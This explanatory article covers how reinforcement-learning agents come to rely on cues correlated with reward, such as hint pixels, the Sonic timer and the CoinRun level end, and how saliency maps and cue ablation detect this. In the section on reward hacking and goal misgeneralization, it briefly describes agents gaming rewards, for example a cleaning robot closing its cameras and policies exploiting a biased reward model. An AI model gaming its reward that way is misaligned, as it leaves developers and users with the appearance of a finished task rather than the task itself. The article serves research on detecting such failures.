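# Agents that rely on observation artifacts correlated with reward, and how to catch them

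## How an irrelevant cue can come to steer an agent

An observation artifact is a feature of an agent's input that correlates with success in training, although the task does not depend on it. For example, if a video game runs the same way every time, the on-screen clock predicts the right next move about as reliably as the obstacles do. An agent that acts on the clock will play well until something changes the timing. Researchers have found such reliance in programs that play games, imitate drivers, control robots and call software tools, and in models that grade language models' answers. It is hard to notice because performance in training looks the same with or without it.

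In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation (a camera image, a game screen, a piece of text) and produces an action. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

In reinforcement learning the environment also returns a number after each action, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the total goes up. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximize as

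$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The state is the full situation at time $t$, and the observation may show only part of it. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula doesn't account for how the policy chooses its actions, so two policies that take the same actions in every training situation earn the same $J$, even if one computes its actions from the obstacles and the other from the clock.

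Behavioral cloning trains a policy without a reward. It records an expert, such as a human driver, performing the task, then trains the policy to predict the expert's actions from the recorded observations. This policy can come to rely on an irrelevant cue too, because a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes may predict braking as accurately as a pedestrian in the road does.

A cue is any feature of the observation that a policy could use. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses an artifact in place of the features the task depends on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures made the same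 way but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules solve the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). People expect shape to be the right rule, but nothing in the pictures marks it as such, so a cue counts as an artifact only relative to a task that somebody intended.

### A cue that costs nothing in training

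A worked example with two numbers shows why success in training says so little. Suppose the correct action $s$ is +1 or −1, each half the time. The observation contains a true feature $x$, which always equals $s$, and a cue $c$, which also equals $s$ throughout training although nothing in the task ties the two together. Let the policy be a weighted average:

$$a=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)c$$

The policy uses only the true feature at $\alpha=1$ and only the cue at $\alpha=0$. In training, $x=c=s$, so $a=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)s=s$ and the error is zero for every $\alpha$.

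Now let $c$ be +1 or −1 at random, independently of $s$. The error becomes $a-s=(1-\alpha)(c-s)$. Half the time $c$ happens to equal $s$ and the error vanishes; the other half $c=-s$, and $(c-s)^2=4$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-s)^2\right]=(1-\alpha)^2\left(\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 4\right)=2(1-\alpha)^2$$

That is 0.02 at $\alpha=0.9$, 0.5 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 2 at $\alpha=0$, so these policies, which were indistinguishable in training, now differ by up to a factor of a hundred. Training reward cannot reveal $\alpha$, and neither can a held-out test set of any size in which $c$ still equals $s$. Even a test with a random cue can miss moderate reliance on the cue if it records only whether the action has the right sign. At $\alpha=0.6$, a wrong cue shrinks the output from $s$ to $0.2s$, which still has the right sign.

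Because the reward does not determine $\alpha$, its value depends partly on the policy's initial weights. We can train the policy $a=w_x x+w_c c$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Because $x$ and $c$ are equal in training, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value. Training ends at $\alpha=0.5$ if both weights start at zero, and at $\alpha=0.3$ if $w_c$ starts 0.4 higher than $w_x$.

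Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same family of equally good solutions in a linear control problem. They proved for a one-step version that gradient descent cannot remove the part of a randomly initialized policy that reads the irrelevant portion of the observation. Gradient descent recovers the intended policy better when there are more training levels, each with a different irrelevant portion. The network's design also affects which shortcuts are possible. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters at every position of an image.

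### Where the correlation comes from

In the example the equality of $c$ and $s$ was simply given. In practice it has at least four sources:

- Time and repetition: where an environment runs the same way each time, anything that advances steadily goes with progress, like the scoreboard and timer in the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*.
- Effects of the agent's own actions: an agent that has settled into a routine makes its position, or its last few moves, predict facts that it would otherwise have to observe or remember.
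- Another party that tracks the true feature: in a simulated world that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe, a partner bot visited colored spheres in the rewarded order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.
- The way somebody assembled a dataset: a classifier whose training pictures of wolves all contained snow labeled snowy pictures "wolf", and the language model agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tied superficial cues in a prompt to particular tools.

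An agent can also produce the correlation itself, which is perhaps the least obvious of these cases. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a small maze. A green or purple signal appears at the start and then disappears, and the agent must walk to the goal of the matching color at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. At first, the agent has to remember the signal. But once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location alone identifies the right goal, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

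Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed agents from one path onto the other. For policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own experience, the return in the icy maze first rose during training and then declined as the agents committed to their paths, so further training made the reliance worse. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones during training prevented the decline in this maze, but it was not enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

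This effect is called policy confounding. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, and here the confounder is the policy. Researchers can expose the effect with an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route is certain to receive a reward of +1, but if it is placed there by hand, the reward may be +1 or −1, since the signal may have been either color. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, contrasts this with work on imitation learning, where the correlation was already in the recordings and the agent played no role in forming it.

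### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking is one of two better-known failures that resemble reliance on an artifact. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a common example, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its cameras. The fault is in the reward function or in a gap in the environment's rules.

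*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a true reward and its proxy are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. An agent can rely on an artifact without any such disagreement. The reward can be exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent can earn it in full by doing the task, until the cue stops being correlated with the task.

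The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

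An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so measuring how completely it ignores the coin requires a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the difference may well come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner check in their own replication. They made the coin invisible and the agent's reward stayed nearly the same, so the coin itself had almost no influence on what the agent did.

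Langosco and colleagues also asked which feature had taken the coin's place, and found that it differed between the policy and the critic, a second network used in training to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the policy had learned to go right. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An attribution map of the critic also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. Attribution on the critic would therefore have identified the wrong cue for the policy.

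When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rarer exceptions might not suffice. A level gives no training signal against the proxy goal ("go to the corner") if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). Other levels can give such a signal, but training stops short of the best possible return. If the share of those other levels is no larger than that shortfall (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still pass as good enough. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it. Similarly, in the worked example, if $c$ is random in only 2% of training cases, the policy that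 uses only the cue has an average error of 0.04, which is easy to overlook.

CoinRun is a clear example of how this failure differs from reward hacking. The reward for the coin was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved, whereas an agent that hacks its reward scores well. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is wrong in reward hacking but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization.

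The boundary between goal misgeneralization and artifact reliance is less sharp. CoinRun is a case of both, because the right-hand end of the level accompanied the coin in training and the agent pursued that end with its skills intact. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent keeps its skills. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, which they count as goal misgeneralization. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they don't count that. Similarly, an agent that can no longer act competently when its timer disappears has relied on an artifact without pursuing any other goal. Goal misgeneralization can also occur without an artifact. In another game of Langosco and colleagues, agents that needed keys to open chests kept collecting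 keys they could no longer use. The keys were not an artifact, because the task depends on them.

Reliance on artifacts overlaps with reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to predict how good an answer is. Such a model can learn a shortcut, for instance that long answers are good, and *DynaCF* (2026) describes how training a policy against it can amplify the bias into reward hacking. The policy is then exploiting the reward model's reliance on an artifact. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as other names for reward hacking, but the distinction is useful because fixing a hacked reward requires a better reward, while the CoinRun agent needed only coins in other places.

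### Ways of looking for the reliance

Researchers look for such reliance in several ways, and the worked example shows what each tries to measure.

Attribution assigns each part of an observation a share of the model's output. A saliency map shows these shares as a heat map over the image. In the example, the derivative of $a$ with respect to $c$ is $1-\alpha$, which is exactly how much the agent relies on the cue. In a neural network, however, the shares change from one observation to the next and may not match what the agent does when the cue changes.

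Cue ablation tests whether the policy needs the cue by removing or masking it. In the example, setting $c$ to 0 shrinks the output from $s$ to $\alpha s$. Researchers can also mask the cue during training to test whether an agent can learn the task without it and whether it then performs better in new situations.

Cue randomization sets the cue to values unrelated to the rest of the situation and measures how much performance drops. In the example, the drop is $2(1-\alpha)^2$. Randomizing the cue during training penalizes reliance on it, which pushes $\alpha$ toward 1.

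Causal imitation learning tries to separate the parts of the observation that influence the expert's action from nuisance variables, so that the policy can use only the former. Recordings in which $x$ and $c$ always agree are not enough to do this, so these methods need something more, such as trials in the environment, questions to the expert or assumptions about what causes what.

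## Hint pixels and watermarks: what saliency maps can show

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of attribution on game-playing agents, using a shortcut the researchers built themselves. They took a strong agent as the expert in each of three Atari games, *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each possible action, and lit the one for the expert's most likely action. They then trained new agents by behavioral cloning to predict the expert's choices. An agent could do this by reading the hint and ignoring the game.

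Control agents went through the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself. Greydanus and colleagues stopped training after 3 million frames. By then all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and nobody watching them play could tell the control agents from the "overfit" agents, which had received true hints. Saliency maps distinguished the two groups in all three games, because the overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels. The researchers showed this in example frames but gave no numerical measure of the difference.

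### How perturbation saliency works

Their method measures how much the policy's output changes when one part of the image becomes harder to read. For a frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, it works as follows:

1. Blur a small region around $(i,j)$:

$$I'_t=I_t+M_{ij}\odot(B_t-I_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ has values between 0 and 1. It is largest at $(i,j)$ and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the frame is blurry near $(i,j)$ and unchanged farther away.

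2. Run the network on the altered frame and read off its logits $\pi_u$, the raw action scores that a final step converts into probabilities. These agents have a memory, and the frames before $t$ stay as they were.

3. Take half the squared change in the logits, where $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with the last one altered:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

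4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 locations on a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Enlarge the resulting grid and lay it over the frame as color.

The blur is meant to remove information without adding any. A gray square would add edges that the network might react to. Blurring a lit hint pixel spreads its brightness over its neighbors, so the agent can no longer tell which action it marks. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. As a result, a region counts as important if blurring it raises every logit by the same amount, even though the action probabilities don't change.

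Earlier work on agents mostly used gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, which takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. This takes much less compute because the network doesn't have to run again for every location. But a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, and the change with the largest effect may not look like anything that occurs in the game.

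Gradient and perturbation maps can disagree badly about the same cue. Suppose an agent's output depends on a hint $c$ through $\tanh(5c)$, which is almost flat at $c=1$. The derivative there is about 0.0009, so a gradient map would show the hint as nearly irrelevant. Removing the hint by setting $c=0$ changes the output from almost 1 to 0, which gives a perturbation score of about 0.5. Even when the two methods rank the features the same way, their colors represent different quantities. In the previous section's example, with $\alpha=0.6$, the gradients for the true feature and the cue are 0.6 and 0.4, while the perturbation scores for setting each to zero are 0.18 and 0.08.

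Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Breakout* agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They compared gradient maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the input pixels by passing it back layer by layer. The LRP maps highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel that good players dig through the bricks. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball instead of on it, probably because a ball in those places would have changed the prediction most, and they did not highlight the tunnel.

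### What viewers concluded from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two *Breakout* agents, one overfit and one control, and answered questions about them. Then they watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
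|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The group was small, and the number of students who picked the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the change may come from watching the agents a second time. If the 26 students who picked an agent in the second round had guessed, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. The written answers are better evidence that the maps mattered, since students who switched generally said they did so after seeing the overfit agent attend mainly to "the green dots". When asked what information that agent primarily used, 67.7% of students named the ball before they saw the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterward.

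About a quarter of the students still called the overfit agent more robust. Some may have misread the maps, which in some frames highlighted the ball as well as the hint pixels. But misreading doesn't fully explain this, because 21 students identified the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information and only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three therefore recognized the reliance but didn't conclude that the control agent was more robust. To conclude that, they had to know that the hint pixels had been added to the game and could disappear. A viewer who thinks the pixels are part of the game has no particular reason to distrust an agent that relies on them.

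A larger study from the same university also found that saliency maps gave non-experts only modest help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars that split the agent's predicted reward by type, both, or neither. The researchers then graded each person's description of how the agent made decisions. People who saw saliency maps did somewhat better than people who did not, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.0858). The group that saw both maps and bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005).

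### The copyright tag on horse pictures

In a well-known case, attribution revealed a cue that nobody had planted, though in an image classifier rather than an agent. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. It was trained to recognize horses and 19 other kinds of object using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Its LRP heat maps for horses concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag.

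Test scores had hidden the problem, because the test pictures contained the same tags. On horses, the classifier had an average precision of 80.45%, almost the same as the 81.60% of a neural network whose heat maps centered on the horse and rider. Across all 20 classes the gap was much larger, with 59.99% for the classifier and 72.12% for the network. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labeled it "horse".

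The researchers also automated part of the search by grouping similar heat maps. For horses this produced four groups, two of which centered on the tag. Using the same method, they found that the neural network recognized airplanes partly by the padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square, which they had missed when looking through the heat maps by hand.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give reason to think that the highlighted tag proved little before anyone edited a picture. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier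 separates two classes (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark carried no information.

But five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings used on the horses, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training or evenly spread over cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network produced similar maps. So the convincing evidence about the horse classifier comes from the tests in which the researchers removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

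*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a partial safeguard in which researchers randomize the network's layers one after another and recompute the map each time. If the map barely changes, it depends more on the image than on the network. The control agents in the hint-pixel experiment were a better safeguard. Their frames also had hint pixels at the top, so if bright pixels alone had caused the highlighting, the control agents' maps should have shown it too.

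### Watermarks and displays in front of agents

There appears to be no documented case of an agent that relied on a watermark. Some developers take precautions against this, since many train agents on internet videos. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on recordings of the game *Minecraft* after removing segments with watermarks, channel logos or a video feed of the player's face. They did this for simplicity and to save computation, and thought a large enough model trained on all the videos would likely still play well.

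Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) faced a problem much closer to hint pixels in *NitroGen*. They trained a game-playing agent on 40,000 hours of video in which players displayed their controller on screen, with the pressed buttons highlighted. The researchers read the players' actions off this display and used them as training labels. Each frame therefore showed its own label, apart from small delays, but the display would be missing when the agent played for itself. They masked the controller in all the videos "to prevent models from exploiting it as a shortcut". This too was a precaution, so it doesn't show how strongly an agent would have relied on the display.

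An agent can have a good reason to attend to a display. In a version of CoinRun, the platform game from the previous section, two gray squares in the top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed so that a network without memory can infer motion from a single frame. In one trained agent, an internal feature that responded to coins also responded strongly to the horizontal-speed square when the agent was running right at full speed. A saliency map that highlights this corner could look much like a map of an agent reading hint pixels, but the agent needs to know its speed to jump well. Cue ablation would not distinguish the two cases either, because an agent will probably also play worse without its speed display. Relying on the display is a problem only if it will be missing or inaccurate in the situations where people want to use the agent.

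Researchers also tested attribution on this agent by editing its weights to remove a feature that attribution had linked to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. When they left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20%. The agent therefore did use the feature that attribution had found, but it also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

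### Why a planted cue is the easiest test

The hint pixels were close to an ideal target for a saliency map. They were small, visible, fixed in place, and present in every frame, and the experimenters knew about them beforehand. An artifact that arises by accident may have none of these properties.

A heat map can only show where a cue is, which helps little if the cue is spread over the whole image. When perturbation saliency blurs an evenly colored area, the inside of the area doesn't change, so it scores zero even if the agent's action depends entirely on the area's color.

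Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared visible and diffuse cues in classifiers of X-rays and dog pictures. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of those images to the marked class. Greydanus and colleagues reported no such measurement for their overfit agents. The attribution methods located the tag and the stripes but had difficulty locating the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not use it.

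For a saliency map to reveal a cue, the cue usually has to be present in the image being examined, too. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier whose training pictures of automobiles had a white square in one corner. It scored 98.0% on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it. The peak of its saliency map fell on that corner in 96% of the marked pictures but only 56% of the clean ones. With Grad-CAM, an attribution method that works from a late layer of the network, the figure for clean pictures rose to 92%. But when *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified picture that lacked a planted patch, the map did not reveal the patch. An analyst can therefore miss an occasional cue by examining frames that lack it.

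Knowing the cue in advance helps people interpret saliency maps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5, and warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. For a classifier that relied on such a cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among people who saw saliency maps, with or without the warning. Only one group rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. People in that group had received the warning and saw results from a method that tests directly for a named concept.

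Attribution can find cues that nobody suspected, as it did with the horse tag, although that tag too was small, visible and common. Most agents also lack a control agent trained with a randomized cue. Greydanus and colleagues had none when they inferred from saliency maps that their *Pong* agent had overfit to its opponent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps of such agents as primarily an exploratory tool. The maps can also mislead, as *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found by intervening on the games.

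## The scoreboard and timer in Sonic the Hedgehog

Unlike the hint pixels, which researchers had planted, the cue that Song and colleagues found came with the game. They trained agents on *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through long levels, mostly from left to right. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the timer in the top left corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. Song and colleagues call reliance on such artifacts observational overfitting.

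The levels come from a benchmark that Nichol, Pfau and colleagues introduced in *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) to measure how well agents transfer skills to new levels. It has 47 training levels and 11 test levels, which mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in different layouts. Reward is proportional to how far right the character has moved, totaling 9,000 at the end of a level. Finishing also earns a bonus, which starts at 1,000 and falls to zero over about five minutes.

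The timer is a good guide in training because every attempt at a level starts from the same saved state and unfolds in nearly the same way. The benchmark randomly delays about a quarter of the agent's actions, but only by a sixtieth of a second.

Song and colleagues trained their agents to a reward of 5,000, then trained another agent that saw only the scoreboard, which also reached 5,000. The scoreboard includes the timer, but it is unclear how the agent did this on many levels, since the timer starts from zero on each. The scoreboard also shows the score and ring count, which may have helped the agent tell the levels apart. The result shows that the scoreboard is enough to earn the training reward, but it does not show that an agent that sees the whole screen relies on the scoreboard.

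For more direct evidence, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured the mean reward on the test levels. They did this with two convolutional networks, NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1052 | 1141 |
| IMPALA | 1130 | 1250 |

Both networks improved, by about 8% and 11%. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40, so they are probably real, although Song and colleagues don't give the number of runs.

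This experiment compares agents trained under different conditions, so it doesn't measure how much an ordinary agent relies on the timer once trained. Song and colleagues don't report a test that would measure this, such as changing the timer while an ordinary agent plays and seeing whether its actions change.

### Why covering one cue helped only a little

Even with a rectangle covering the scoreboard, the agents scored far below 5,000 on the test levels. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test episodes began at various positions within the levels.) One likely reason is that the rectangle left other cues visible. The background moves left as the character moves right, so the clouds and textures are also correlated with progress.

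The worked example from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose the observation contains the true feature and $n$ cues, all equal to the correct action $s$ in training. If all weights start at zero, gradient descent gives each input a weight of $1/(n+1)$. Now let every cue be +1 or −1 at random. If $k$ of them are wrong, the action is off by $2k/(n+1)$, and since $\mathbb{E}[k^2]=n(n+1)/4$, the expected squared error is

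$$\frac{4}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{4}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With two cues, the error is 0.67, and masking one of them throughout training and testing lowers it to 0.5. With ten cues, masking one lowers the error only from 0.909 to 0.900, because most of its weight shifts to the remaining cues. A small gain from masking a cue is therefore weak evidence that the agent hardly used it.

The agents may also have had too few levels to train on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents struggled to generalize from the few Sonic training levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure. An agent that ignored every artifact could still fail on an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles.

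### Separating the task from its appearance

To study the effect of appearance alone, Song and colleagues built environments in which nothing else changes between levels. The agent's observation is

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h(f(s),g_\theta(s))$$

Here $s$ is the underlying state and $\theta$ identifies the level. The function $f$ is the same for all levels and produces the useful part of the observation, such as the character, monsters and items. The function $g_\theta$ varies by level and produces the rest, such as the background. The function $h$ combines the two parts, in most of the paper's experiments by putting them side by side.

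The rules and rewards don't depend on $\theta$, so a policy that responds only to $f(s)$ earns the same on every level. Any systematic drop on new levels must come from responding to $g_\theta(s)$. An agent can easily learn to rely on $g_\theta(s)$ because it is computed from the true state and can contain everything the agent needs, but the way it encodes that information changes from level to level.

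Song and colleagues suggest that the Sonic scoreboard can count as part of $g_\theta(s)$. Its digits look the same on every level, but a reading of 30 seconds corresponds to a different situation on each.

### What gradient descent leaves in place

The simplest of these environments is a linear control problem. The state is a list of numbers, and both $f$ and $g_\theta$ multiply it by a matrix. The matrix $W_c$ for $f$ is the same in every level, while the matrix $W_\theta$ for $g_\theta$ is random for each level. Both satisfy $W^\top W=I$, so neither loses information. By default, $f$ produces 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ produces 1,000. The policy multiplies the whole observation $o$ by a matrix $K$.

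Suppose the best action is $P_\star s$. With a single training level, the following policy is optimal for every value of $\alpha$:

$$K=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha P_\star W_c^\top & (1-\alpha)P_\star W_\theta^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

To check this, multiply by the observation:

$$Ko=\alpha P_\star W_c^\top W_c s+(1-\alpha)P_\star W_\theta^\top W_\theta s=P_\star s$$

On a new level with matrix $W_{\theta'}$, the second term contains $W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}$ instead of $W_\theta^\top W_\theta$. This product is random with mean zero, so the agent produces a weakened version of the right action, $\alpha P_\star s$, plus an error that depends on the level.

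A one-step version shows where training ends up. The state consists of $n$ random numbers, the agent adds its action to them, and the cost is half the squared length of the result. The right action is therefore $-s$. If $M_\theta$ denotes $W_c$ stacked on top of $W_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla C=(I+KM_\theta)M_\theta^\top$$

Every update ends in $M_\theta^\top$, so it can change $K$ only along the $n$ directions that occur in that level's observations. If $n=10$ and $g_\theta$ produces $p=1000$ numbers, there are 1,010 directions, and the policy keeps its random initial weights in the other 1,000. These weights don't hurt performance on the training level, but they affect the agent's actions on a level whose observations point in other directions.

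Song and colleagues calculated the expected cost on new levels after training on $m$ levels whose matrices $W_\theta$ are mutually orthogonal. With initial weights of standard deviation $\psi$, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1+\frac{nm}{p}\right)+\frac{\psi^2n^2}{2}\left(\frac{m+2}{m+1}-\frac{m^2n}{(m+1)p}\right)$$

The first term is present even if all weights start at zero. In that case, training gives the shared part of the observation a weight of $\alpha=m/(m+1)$, which is 0.5 for one level, as in the worked example. More levels help because each one strengthens the same weights on $f$ but only its own weights on $g_\theta$. The second term comes from the initial weights that training never removed. For $n=10$, $p=1000$ and $\psi=0.1$, the formula gives:

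| Training levels | Cost with zero initial weights | Added cost from random initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

For comparison, an agent that does nothing has a cost of 5. The learned reliance on $g_\theta$ fades quickly as levels are added, but the leftover weights remain a problem until the levels together cover nearly all the directions, which takes about 100 levels here.

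In experiments on the full control problem, where actions have consequences over many steps, the gap between training and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the size of $g_\theta$. The one-step formula doesn't predict this growth, since its cost barely changes when $p$ is already large. Song and colleagues suggest that the full problem's more complicated cost function leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

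### Extra layers and width

Song and colleagues then split the policy matrix into a product of several matrices, which amounts to adding linear layers. A product of matrices is still a single matrix, so the extra layers don't allow any new policies. Yet the gap shrank when they added or widened layers, and the combined matrix $K$ ended up with smaller norms. They attribute this to implicit regularization, in which the training process favors some solutions over others even though the objective doesn't distinguish them. Formulas that bound the gap in supervised learning had very little predictive power here.

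Results varied more with nonlinear networks. On simulated control tasks, adding or widening layers often helped, but the effect depended on the task and the activation function. Adding tanh layers helped in *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole, but could hurt training itself in *HalfCheetah*, where the agent controls a simulated runner.

In a counterpart to the scoreboard-only experiment, they showed networks only $g_\theta(s)$, with linear control as the underlying task. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels this way but not 50. IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE, which has the most parameters of the three, failed even with 2. When the image contained both parts, IMPALA-LARGE generalized best to new levels, followed by IMPALA and then NatureCNN. So whether an agent can succeed from an artifact alone depends on its network, and a larger network doesn't necessarily memorize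 more.

Using a larger network does not solve the problem by itself, though. On 100 levels of CoinRun, the large image-classification network VGG-16 scored 9.0 in training but 3.0 on new levels, while a version of IMPALA-LARGE scored 10.0 in training and 5.5 on new levels.

### Masking and randomizing a cue in training

Covering the scoreboard changes the training data instead of the network. Randomizing the cue does too, but the two have different effects on what the agent learns. Take the policy $a=w_xx+w_cc$ from the worked example. While both inputs equal $s$, the error is zero whenever $w_x+w_c=1$. If $c$ is instead +1 or −1 at random, independently of $s$, the expected squared error becomes

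$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-s)^2\right]=(w_x-1)^2+w_c^2$$

The only best policy is now $w_x=1$ and $w_c=0$. The cue no longer carries information about the right action, so any weight on it adds noise, and gradient descent pushes that weight toward zero.

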